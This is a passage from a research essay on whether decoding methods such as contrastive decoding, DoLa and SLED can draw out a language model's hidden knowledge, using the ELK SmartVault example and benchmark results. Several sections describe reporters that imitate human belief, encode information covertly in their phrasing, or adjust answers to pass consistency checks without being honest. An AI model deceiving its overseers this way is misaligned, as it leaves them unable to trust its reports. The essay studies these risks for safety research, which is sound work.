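Contrastive decoding compares the model's probabilities with those of a weaker model. Suppose the weaker model is also a human simulator but is less confident, giving 0.80 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no". Dividing the stronger model's probabilities by the weaker model's gives about 1.19 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", so this method also favours "yes". The usual cutoff, a tenth of the stronger model's top probability, would exclude "no" anyway, because the stronger model gives it 0.05, which is below the cutoff of 0.095.

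A different weaker model could reverse the answer. If it gave "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the ratios would be 0.96 and 5, and contrastive decoding with a looser cutoff would answer "no" in both scenes. That answer would be correct for the theft but a false alarm for the untouched diamond.

The table below shows the results of applying several rules to the original probabilities. The majority vote takes five independent samples and gives the more common answer. The contrast uses the less confident weaker model, has no cutoff, and samples from the resulting probabilities.

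| Decoding rule | Chance of "yes" in either scene | Chance of being right, diamond in place | Chance of being right, diamond gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 81% | 81% | 19% |
| Majority vote of five | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Contrast, then sampling | 83% | 83% | 17% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last two columns add up to 100% in every row. If a rule answers "yes" with probability $r$ in both scenes, it is right with probability $r$ when the diamond is in place and $1-r$ when it is gone. A rule that depends only on these numbers can therefore lower one error rate only by raising the other by the same amount.

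This failure might barely show up on an ordinary test. If hidden thefts make up 1% of scenes, a rule that always answers "yes" is right 99% of the time, and no rule that uses only these probabilities can do better. Hidden thefts may be much more common among the plans the SmartVault selects, because it searches for plans that look good on camera.

The example assumes that the rule doesn't interpret the prompt. If the prompts list the vault's actions, they differ between the scenes, and a rule that read them could in principle answer differently. But the rule would then have to work out what the actions do, which is what the predictor is for. Similarly, if the weaker model in contrastive decoding could detect the tampering, the information would come from that model and not from the one whose knowledge the owner wants.

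### Models with identical outputs

A more general version of the argument compares two models that give identical probabilities after every possible prompt. A decoding rule applied to both, with the same random numbers if it uses any, picks the same first token because both models start from the same context and give the same probabilities. The contexts then remain identical, so the rule picks the same second token, and so on to the end of the text. The outputs also match if the rule searches through many continuations, repeatedly rephrases the question, takes a vote or contrasts each model with a third one, because it still receives the same probabilities from both models.

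Now suppose that one model represents the theft in its hidden states and the other does not. A rule that uses only token probabilities will produce the same text from both. If the rule makes the first model report the theft, it will make the second report it too, so the report is not evidence that the first model represents the theft.

The proof of this conclusion requires that the outputs be exactly identical on all prompts and that the decoding rule use nothing else about the model. It does not show that any real model with hidden knowledge meets the first requirement.

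Christiano and colleagues think a successful training strategy will need information beyond a reporter's behaviour, because many reporters can earn a good score and some of them will misbehave in new situations. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. They count an agent as honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, and they describe the problem with causal influence diagrams, which show how an agent's decisions and the variables around it affect one another.

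The theorem of Friedl and colleagues rules out a strategy that is certain to work, but not one that usually works. They state it for training strategies, whereas a decoding method leaves the trained weights unchanged. Developers still choose the settings of decoding methods by looking at behaviour. For DoLa and PruneCD, for instance, they chose layers using questions with known answers. If two settings score equally well on those questions but give different answers about hidden thefts, the scores provide no reason to prefer either one. It is plausible that the theorem extends to this kind of selection.

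### Traces of the truth in the probabilities

Exact identity is a strong assumption that real models may violate. The final logits are computed from a hidden state that contains information about the tampering, so some of that information could easily affect them. Suppose the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.95 when the diamond is in place and 0.93 when it is gone. A rule that answers "yes" only above 0.94 would be right in both scenes using only the model's output.

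Training would do little to remove such a trace. If people reading about the robbed vault would say "yes" 95% of the time, a model that outputs 0.93 has an average loss only about 0.003 above the minimum of 0.199. On this account, small traces are likely, and a proof that assumes there are none has little bearing on a model that has them.

However, standard decoding methods would not use this leak. Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 still produce "yes" in both scenes. So does contrastive decoding with the usual cutoff, because the probability of "no", 0.07, is still below a tenth of the top probability. To use the leak, a designer has to know that 0.94 is the right threshold and that a lower probability indicates theft.

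It is not obvious whether a theft would raise or lower the probability of "yes". Poor lighting might reduce it to 0.92 in a vault where nothing has happened, and a carefully faked video might look cleaner than a real one and raise it to 0.97 after a theft. Labelled examples could settle this, but they would need to include thefts that deceive the people watching. In the thefts that viewers can label, the probability of "yes" falls because a viewer would notice something wrong. A threshold fitted to those cases would separate footage by how suspicious it looks to people. An operator who secretly tampers with the vault could supply some better labels, but only for attacks that people can think of.

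An alternative is to find a reason to trust one direction without labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest one in their practical advice, which is to train many different reporters and reject a plan if even one reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely failed by copying human judgement, so a warning that no human would have given deserves attention. They add that this reasoning no longer holds once training rewards any of the reporters for giving alarming answers or for differing from the others.

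Repeated sampling from a single model is a poor substitute for these reporters. If the model answers "no" with probability 0.05 in both scenes, a hundred samples will include at least one "no" 99.4% of the time, whether or not a theft has occurred. Warnings from separately trained reporters are useful only if something connected with the theft causes them, which is not true of random draws from probabilities that are the same in both scenes.

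The Alignment Research Center found a related problem in some of the 197 proposals it received when it offered prizes for ways to elicit latent knowledge. These proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's hidden state, since a human simulator gives the same answer to any two scenes with the same footage. But a human simulator could use the hidden state as a source of random numbers to choose one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, and answer for that world. With the probabilities above, it would say "no" in about 5% of scenes, at the same rate for intact and robbed vaults, so its answers would vary without indicating which diamonds were missing.

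Outputs can also carry information and still mislead the reader. Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's hidden state. Such a reporter could encode the information in its phrasing. If the designers prevented that and checked the answers for consistency, it could still encode information in its answers to questions that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. The second AI would learn the code, but a person who took the answers literally would be misinformed. These counterexamples describe possible reporters, and the Alignment Research Center considers it a substantial extra assumption that a reporter could do this and still pass consistency checks.

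Experiments with label-free elicitation are more encouraging. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that needs no human labels on a task at which pretrained models far outperform people. Five human annotators answered an estimated 60% of the test questions correctly. The method reached 80%, the same as training with correct labels, while prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. Relying on those annotators to choose the direction of a leak would have given worse results than using a method that ignored them.

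The method works only if the wanted concept is salient (prominent) in the model. The same paper describes a test designed to be impossible, in which the preferred poems were those that mentioned the sun, but the model was asked only which poem was better. The method failed because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) raises the opposite risk, that a dataset contains a feature that people cannot detect and that is more salient to the model than truth. Earlier research had shown that probes trained without labels to find a direction that separates contradictory statements can sort statements by such a feature instead of by truth. In a model trained on human writing, "what people would believe" could plausibly be such a feature.

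### Consistency across questions

A human simulator might also be detectable from the pattern of its answers. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a set of scenes in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. Overall, the vault stops him 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the sensors so that the diamond appears safe. One harmless-looking action, such as repeatedly reading the same location in memory, helps to corrupt the camera. When the vault takes this action, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and predicts that the diamond will look safe in half of those scenes. People notice the action but don't think it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

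A direct translator reports tampering in 49% of these scenes and a safe diamond in 1%, with no connection between the two. A human simulator bases its answers on the footage, which shows a diamond in half of the scenes. To a person, tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations for that footage, so the simulator reports each in about 25% of scenes and almost never reports both. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6% of scenes. Checking a reporter's answers across many scenes could reveal this missing overlap, which suggests that the reporter is inferring causes from the footage.

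This check uses only outputs. It is consistent with the argument about identical models because the two reporters give different answers here. But it does not recover the hidden facts, because the human simulator still gives the same answer for all scenes with the same footage. The owner learns that the reporter is unreliable, but not which diamonds are real.

Another check looks for abrupt changes in a reporter's answers across a series of similar scenes. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber puts up a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Putting it up takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. A direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in nearly the same way, whereas a human simulator reports the diamond missing on the first nine attempts and safe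 on the tenth. However, it is difficult to define when two scenes are similar. If a predictor represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the representation but greatly changes what it describes. The same is true of prompts to a language model.

A reporter could also learn to pass consistency checks without becoming honest. Christiano and colleagues sketch a strategy that starts with a human simulator's answers, searches for sets of facts whose correlations would look suspicious, and adjusts the answers to hide the pattern. Making the right adjustments requires identifying where the human model of the world is wrong, which the reporter could do with a model only twice that size. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the human model, this deception may require less computation than honest translation. Christiano and his co-authors consider the argument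 far from conclusive, and they think some consistency check might make honesty require less computation than deception.

Agreement between answers is a weaker test. The Alignment Research Center considered training many reporters and keeping those that agree with the rest, but objected that this helps only if the group includes direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with one another. Majority voting over samples from one model has the same weakness. In the two scenes, it raises the chance of "yes" from 95% to 99.9%.

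Another group of entrants proposed training on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful human evaluators, then extrapolating beyond the last one. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that learns to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in training but still imperfect. Contrastive decoding can resemble this extrapolation when the weaker model stands for a less informed observer and the stronger model for a better informed one. In the example, the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 1.39 in the weaker model and by 2.94 in the stronger one. Another step of the same size would raise the probability of "yes" to 0.99 in both scenes, but the extrapolated observer would still see only the footage.

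### Readouts from inside the network

The argument about identical outputs does not apply to DoLa and SLED, because they also read earlier hidden states. Two models with the same final probabilities can have different early-exit readouts, so a layer-contrastive method can produce different text from them. Whether that text is closer to the truth depends on what the readouts measure.

An early-exit readout uses the model's output matrix, which training has fitted to predict text. Suppose a hidden state $h$ consists of only two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The number $a$ represents how readily a viewer would say "yes", and $b$ is 1 if somebody has tampered with the camera and 0 otherwise. If the output matrix's columns for "yes" and "no" are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the gap between their logits is

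$$u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}} = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})\cdot h = 2a$$

The number $b$ does not affect the gap. If $a$ is 0.69 in an early layer and 1.47 in the last, the probabilities of "yes" are 0.80 and 0.95, the same as in the contrast between two human simulators. DoLa again answers "yes" in both scenes, and the readout cannot detect the tampering even though the model represents it perfectly.

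Real hidden states are much longer, but a comparison of two tokens still depends on only one direction in them. In Llama 3.1 405B, the other 16,383 of the 16,384 dimensions can change the size of the gap between the two tokens through a rescaling step, but not which token ranks higher. Information about tampering might lie partly along that one direction, or it might raise other tokens, such as "hacked". It could therefore show up in the output matrix's token scores, but nothing in the construction of these methods ensures that it will.

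A probe that read $b$ would answer correctly in both scenes. It is hard to find that probe rather than one that reads $a$, because both give the right answer on every scene that people can label correctly. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in discussing interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. A researcher looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might find one that represents a human's belief that the diamond is there. They think its connections to other neurons could reveal the mistake in simple cases. But in the cases that concern them most, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, so it is easy to invent an interpretation that fits.

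The order in which a network computes things also matters. Suppose that in the robbed vault an early layer gives "no" 0.60 and "yes" 0.40, because the network has already computed what happened. Later layers then convert this into what a viewer would say, giving "no" 0.05 and "yes" 0.95. Both methods would favour the false answer, "yes", even more strongly. DoLa's ratio is about 0.08 for "no" and 2.4 for "yes", and its cutoff excludes "no" in any case. SLED would place its entire latent distribution on "yes", because the logits moved towards "yes" between the early layer and the last.

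This order is plausible, since a predictor must in some sense compute what happens before it can compute what the camera will show. Christiano and his co-authors considered using this order by attaching a question-answering output to every layer and favouring the earliest one that works. A direct translator could answer as soon as the predictor had inferred the theft, while a human simulator could answer only after the predictor had predicted the footage.

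They then found a counterexample in which a careful robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the predictor has inferred the tampering, it can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe before it determines whether the robber will take it. Neither early nor late layers are a reliable source of honest answers in general, and a method that always trusts one or the other needs evidence about the particular network.

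### Training text as a standard of fact

SLED's derivation depends on a further assumption about where the truth is to be found. Zhang and colleagues define the goal as bringing a model's output close to what they call the real-world factuality distribution, and they regard the training dataset as representing that distribution. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are the same:

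$$\text{KL}(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_x P_{\text{real}}(x)\ln\frac{P_{\text{real}}(x)}{P_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

In training, the only stand-in for $P_{\text{real}}$ is the next token that somebody wrote. SLED treats the change from an early layer to the last as a step towards $P_{\text{real}}$ and uses it to estimate the facts. Most writers get a question such as the capital of British Columbia right, so there the text is a reasonable approximation to the truth. SLED's designers set out to improve factual accuracy on questions like this and do not claim to have solved the elicitation problem.

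The approximation fails in the robbed vault. Suppose that writers who see such footage say "yes" 95% of the time. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.20, while a model that recognises the theft and assigns "no" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 2.85. Training therefore pushes the final layer towards the human simulator's answer, and a decoding method that continues in the same direction moves further from the truth. Zhang and colleagues' test on 200 true statements cannot show whether the final layer moves towards the facts or towards what people write, because the two agree on those statements.

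*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) objects to treating text as fact in this way. The sentence "AI will never surpass humans" is not true just because it appears in the training data. The paper takes up the ELK report's concern with hidden causes and argues that predicting only what appears directly in the data is not enough. A model that predicts what people say does not establish whether their claims are true, which is the useful thing to know.

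*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) builds this distinction into a proposed training method, which treats most of what people write as evidence that somebody made a claim. When the data include "Author A wrote X", the system must include "X is true" as a separate hidden variable that may help explain why the author wrote it. The predictor estimates the probability of that variable from everything else in the data, and its estimates should approach those that the laws of probability justify. Whether or not the proposal succeeds, it represents truth and assertion separately during training. A decoding method for an ordinary language model starts with a single set of next-token scores, which describe what somebody would write.

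### Predictors that already model people

The human simulator is more plausible if the predictor already contains much of it. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour needs a good model of how people reason, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could reuse that model. They consider some sharing almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. In a language model, the same network performs both roles, and it was originally trained to predict what people would say.

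However, they do not base their case on this. Even if designers prevented a reporter from using the predictor's model of people, the reporter could learn its own, and this could still be simpler than translating the predictor's whole picture of the world. They also doubt that sharing the predictor's model would make the elicitation problem easier, and warn that it could bias training towards human imitation.

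The argument that imitation is simpler than translation depends on how large the predictor is and how unfamiliar its concepts are. As the predictor grows, the direct translator can become more complex, while the human simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends on how people think. To count the people in a room, the translator might have to work from solid objects in one predictor, from molecules in a larger one and from atoms in one larger still. With a small predictor that uses familiar concepts, translation may be simpler than imitation, and training might then favour the honest reporter.

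How closely language models resemble the difficult case is an empirical question. Christiano and his co-authors say these models might think mostly in human concepts, but that some of their thinking might also have no short explanation in human terms. They did not think their counterexamples proved the problem unsolvable. In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution is possible.

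## Benchmark experiments on truthfulness and factual accuracy

The most favourable results for decoding methods come from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of popular misconceptions. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered only "You smash a mirror." The largest version, with 175 billion weights, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

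Lin and colleagues define imitative falsehoods as false answers that are common in the training text. Errors such as GPT-3's wrong answer to 1241 × 123 have a different cause, and larger models should make fewer of them. Imitative falsehoods should become more frequent as models get better at predicting text, and in their tests the largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the misconceptions caused most of the difficulty, rather than the form of the questions.

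This makes TruthfulQA a natural test of decoding as a way to elicit knowledge. On these questions, a human simulator would often repeat a superstition or an urban legend. If a model repeats one under greedy decoding but answers correctly under another decoding method, it probably had the information it needed for the correct answer, because the weights are the same both times. The new method has moved the model's output away from what people commonly say, which looks like a step from the human simulator towards the direct translator.

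### Gains on TruthfulQA and FACTOR

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa in 2023 on four of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion weights. In the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, the models wrote their own answers, and a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the purpose rated each answer for truthfulness and informativeness. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both truthful and informative. Contrastive decoding used LLaMA-7B as the weaker model, so it has no score for LLaMA-7B.

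| Model | Ordinary decoding | Contrastive decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 | – | 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 | 36.7 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

DoLa raised the score by 12 to 17 points at every model size. On LLaMA-7B it came within three points of inference-time intervention, which alters the model's hidden states using a classifier trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers. DoLa also raised the score of MPT-7B, a model from another developer, from 26.6% to 46.0%.

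Some individual answers fit the optimistic reading. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, LLaMA-33B answered July 4, 1776 with ordinary decoding and August 2, the correct date, with DoLa. With ordinary decoding, it also repeated the common belief that people must wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person, but with DoLa it answered that they can go to the police immediately.

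DoLa's gains were smaller on FACTOR, a benchmark of longer passages, where it improved accuracy on the news and Wikipedia questions by 0.2 to 3.7 points. Each FACTOR question gives the opening of a passage and four continuations, one true statement from a body of text and three false variations of it, and the test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each (*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, 2023). DoLa also added 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it added 1 to 3 points for the three larger models and slightly lowered the score of the smallest. Generation took 1% to 8% longer with DoLa.

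SLED's designers report gains on newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion weights, and reported accuracy up to 20% higher than with existing decoding methods. In September 2025 Rashtchian and Juan reported improvements on the open-weight models Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and Mistral. On two difficult datasets, SLED's accuracy was up to 16% higher than with ordinary decoding and DoLa, and decoding took about 4% longer than with DoLa. These maximum gains are the best results among many combinations of model and test, so the typical gain is smaller. Still, the results make it unlikely that comparing layers helps only the LLaMA models of 2023.

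### Which answer ranks first

In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each of several reference answers, some true and some false, instead of having it write an answer. The MC1 score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the single best true answer a higher probability than every false one. The MC2 score is the share of the total probability assigned to true answers.

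MC2 can rise substantially while MC1 stays the same. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to the best true answer, 0.15 to another true answer and 0.60 to a popular falsehood. Its MC2 score for this question is 40%, and its answer is wrong under MC1. If a decoding method changes the probabilities to 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, MC2 rises to 60%, but the answer is still wrong under MC1 because the falsehood still ranks first.

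Something similar happened with DoLa. The next table gives the scores with and without DoLa from the original paper and from *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, which repeated the experiment in 2026.

| Model | MC1, 2023 | MC1, 2026 | MC2, 2023 | MC2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 25.3 → 34.6 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 40.4 → 56.5 |
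| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 28.3 → 30.5 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 42.7 → 59.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 30.4 → 32.0 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 47.1 → 57.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 30.8 → 33.3 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 46.5 → 58.7 |

In the 2023 results, MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 rose clearly only for the smallest model. MC1 rose by 0.3 points for LLaMA-65B, which is two or three of the 817 questions, and fell for LLaMA-33B. Chuang and colleagues describe MC1 as a "winner takes all" measure that fluctuates more than the others, so the fall may mean little. The 2026 results are a little better for DoLa, with MC1 gains of 1.6 to 2.5 points on the three larger models. They also include two newer models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, for which MC1 rose by 5.3 and 4.3 points. But DoLa's highest MC1 score in either study was 36.8%, so on more than 60% of the questions a false answer still ranked above the best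 true one.

About half of DoLa's MC2 gain for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA depends on leaving out the method's final softmax. Chuang and colleagues left it out only for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, because the scores were better without it. MC2 rose from 40.6% to 52.2% with the softmax and to 63.8% without it, while MC1 was almost the same either way, at 31.9% and 32.2%. Without the softmax, the tokens' scores are not probabilities, and their sum can depend heavily on an answer's length. For instance, a nearly uniform early readout would add about the same positive amount for every token, which would favour longer answers. It is unclear whether this happened in LLaMA-7B, but a score that changes so much with the final step is a poor measure of what the model knows.

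The refinements to DoLa proposed in 2026 also had mixed results. For LLaMA-7B, the best of the three attention-based rules in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection* raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8% but lowered MC1 from 34.6% to 33.4%. For Mistral-7B, none of the three rules changed any of DoLa's scores by more than 0.2 points.

### Declining to answer

When scoring open-ended answers, Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" is truthful even where the model could have answered. A model that gave this reply to all 817 questions would get a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also rate informativeness, and their results show the need for it. Changing the prompt markedly affected how truthful GPT-3 was, but not the percentage of its answers that were both truthful and informative.

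With contrastive decoding, LLaMA-33B was truthful 81.5% of the time, the highest figure in Chuang and colleagues' experiments, but it also declined to answer 62.7% of the questions. The last column below gives the percentage of truthful answers among the questions the model tried to answer. It is calculated from the published figures, assuming that every refusal was counted as truthful in those figures.

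| Model and decoding method | Truthful | Declined | Truthful when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, ordinary | 62.5 | 38.1 | 39 |
| LLaMA-33B, contrastive decoding | 81.5 | 62.7 | 50 |
| LLaMA-33B, DoLa | 56.4 | 8.2 | 53 |
| LLaMA-65B, ordinary | 50.2 | 19.1 | 38 |
| LLaMA-65B, contrastive decoding | 75.0 | 44.6 | 55 |
| LLaMA-65B, DoLa | 54.3 | 4.8 | 52 |

Both methods improved the answers the models did give, so refusals are not the whole explanation. The comparison is rough because each method left different questions unanswered, and a model that declines the hardest questions will look more accurate on the rest.

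Chuang and colleagues suspect that the refusals came from the prompt, which tells the model to say "I have no comment" in some cases. LLaMA-33B follows instructions better than LLaMA-7B, so subtracting the smaller model's scores makes that reply more likely.

DoLa, by contrast, made the models answer more often. For LLaMA-33B, the percentage of truthful replies fell from 62.5% to 56.4% as more replies asserted something false, although the paper describes an improvement at every model size. For a question about the effects of red shoes, ordinary decoding produced "I have no comment", while DoLa produced the claim that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the rating model marked as false. Users who want information will prefer DoLa's output, but ordinary decoding may suit those who need to avoid false statements.

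A refusal, like a warning from one of several reporters, helps the SmartVault's owner only if something connected with the theft causes the refusal. Refusals that depend on how closely the model follows its prompt therefore do not help the owner.

### Labelled questions behind the settings

The best range of layers for DoLa differed by task, and Chuang and colleagues used labelled questions to choose it. For multiple-choice TruthfulQA, they split the questions in half and picked the range for each half according to the scores on the other. For GSM8K and StrategyQA, they used a tenth of the GSM8K training problems.

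| Model | Range for TruthfulQA | Range for FACTOR, GSM8K and StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16–31 | 0–15 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20–39 | 0–19 |
| LLaMA-33B | 40–59 | 0–19 |
| LLaMA-65B | 60–79 | 0–19 |

TruthfulQA scores were best with the highest range of layers at every model size, while scores on the other tasks were best with the lowest. Chuang and colleagues suggest that contrasting with high layers works best for TruthfulQA because its answers are short and depend on a few factual words. The passages in FACTOR are long and contain many words that state no fact, and they suggest that contrasting with low layers disturbs those words less. As some evidence, they report that in news text with the names marked, the layer that differed most from the last one was layer 0 in about 36% of cases when the next token belonged to a name, and in about 76% of cases for other tokens.

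Choosing among only two to four ranges carries little risk of overfitting to the test questions. But the choice still depends on checking answers, and Lin and colleagues recommend against choosing settings this way for TruthfulQA. In their strictest setup, researchers do not use TruthfulQA examples to adjust the prompt or any other setting.

A single fixed layer is more sensitive to the data used to choose it. In two samples of GSM8K problems, layer 10 worked best for LLaMA-7B on one and layer 2 on the other, and using the first sample's layer on the second lowered the score. The rule for selecting layers also mattered on FACTOR's Wikipedia questions, where choosing layers at random reduced LLaMA-13B's accuracy from 62.6% to 54.8%, while DoLa's own rule raised it to 66.2%.

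The 2026 study also selected its layer ranges by validation, and they did not always match DoLa's. For LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA, one of the new attention rules did best with layers 20 to 39, whereas DoLa had used layers 40 to 59 in 2023. For Gemma-7B, the upper half of the network was best on both benchmarks. These results give no general rule for choosing which layers to contrast in a new model.

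To use DoLa on questions that people cannot check, they would have to reuse a layer range chosen on questions that they can. Chuang and colleagues did this for one test, a set of open-ended chatbot questions with no validation data, by reusing the range that had worked for GSM8K. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers overall, which suggests that a reused range can work on ordinary requests. For a question about a hidden theft, the owner would not know whether to use the range from TruthfulQA or the one from FACTOR, and would have no score to reveal a bad choice.

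### Reasoning and factual recall

If contrastive decoding worked by bringing out facts that a model holds but does not state, it should help most on tests of simple recall. The results point the other way. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used LLaMA-65B as the stronger model and a model with 1.5 billion weights as the weaker one. They kept the usual plausibility cutoff and used a milder contrast than the original method:

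$$\text{score}(x) = (1+\beta)\,s_{\text{strong}}(x) - \beta\,s_{\text{weak}}(x)$$

Here $s$ is a model's logit and $\beta$ sets the strength of the contrast. When $\beta$ is 0, the stronger model's ranking is unchanged, and as $\beta$ grows, the ranking approaches that of the pure log-ratio. Most of the experiments used $\beta = 0.5$.

On GSM8K, contrastive decoding raised the accuracy of LLaMA-65B from 51.0% to 56.8% and that of LLaMA-30B (also called 33B) from 35.3% to 43.1%. On two tests of factual recall, LLaMA-65B's scores fell slightly, from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, which is multiple-choice, and from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Because TriviaQA's lists of acceptable answers were incomplete, O'Brien and Lewis read 100 answers marked wrong from each method and found that nearly half were right. After correcting for this, the TriviaQA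 score is still slightly lower with contrastive decoding, at about 83.7% compared with 85.8% without it. O'Brien and Lewis had reused the settings from the reasoning tests, and settings tuned for recall might have done better.

The gains in reasoning seem to come from writing out solutions better. O'Brien and Lewis found that contrastive decoding reduced copying from the question. In 100 GSM8K solutions that they checked by hand, it led to fewer missing steps (20 instead of 22) and misunderstandings (21 instead of 24), but more arithmetic errors (8 instead of 4). Each difference is too small to prove much. A clearer sign is that contrastive decoding gave no consistent benefit when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

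The choice of weaker model also strongly affects the results. O'Brien and Lewis found that using a weaker model with 7 billion parameters lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy on GSM8K, and Chuang and colleagues saw it fall from 51.2% to 44.0%. A model of that size can already reason to some extent, so subtracting its token scores removes some of the larger model's reasoning ability.

These experiments contrast two models, and DoLa did improve slightly on FACTOR, which also tests factual accuracy. But the experiments show that a better benchmark score after a contrast doesn't necessarily mean the method has uncovered a stored fact.

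### Contrastive decoding in models that read images

The most thorough tests of whether contrastive decoding works as intended use models that answer questions about images. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture. A common remedy is to run the model on both the real input and a degraded version, then subtract the second run's scores from the first's. Visual contrastive decoding degrades the image by adding noise. The idea is that a model given a noisy image relies on guesses about what pictures usually contain, so the subtraction should remove those guesses.

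In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested visual contrastive decoding on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them. On one group of questions, the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B said "yes" only 39.2% of the time. Visual contrastive decoding raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another group, the model already said "yes" too often, at 54.0%. The same method raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The method made "yes" answers more frequent in both groups, which improved accuracy only where they had been too rare. Yin and colleagues obtained comparable gains by adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible.

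The plausibility cutoff in contrastive decoding is a second source of misleading gains, because many studies compared the method with random sampling. In one example, a model is asked about a mobile phone that is not in the image, and it gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The cutoff removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top probability, which here is 9.1%, so it removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding would also always answer "no", without any contrast.

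Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and trained probes on the model's layers to detect whether the object named in each question was present. The probes succeeded from layer 8 onwards, so the model had the information needed to correct its answers. The researchers then tested whether, among the questions that the model answered "yes", visual contrastive decoding pushed wrong answers away from "yes" more than correct ones. For a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, it did so 52.3% of the time, when chance is 50%. It moved 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes".

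Two related methods that degrade the input in other ways did better on this comparison, at 63.9% and 69.1%, but whether the answer was wrong explained less than 3% of the variation in how far they moved the scores. Bendre and colleagues attribute the failure to the degraded run, which still encodes the object's presence almost as well as the normal run does. Subtracting one run from the other therefore largely cancels that information.

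They also tested replacements that could not contain any information about the image. Adding one constant to the score for "yes" on all 9,000 questions gave an accuracy of 86.86%, better than greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods. In a captioning test, 57.2% of the captions written with visual contrastive decoding mentioned an object that was not in the image. The figure was 51.4% when random noise of similar size replaced the contrast, and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also gave the best captioning results on two other models. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only one 7-billion-parameter model and one benchmark, but a test with an artificial correction confirmed that the measurement would have detected a real effect much smaller than the methods' own shifts.

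### Applying these criticisms to text

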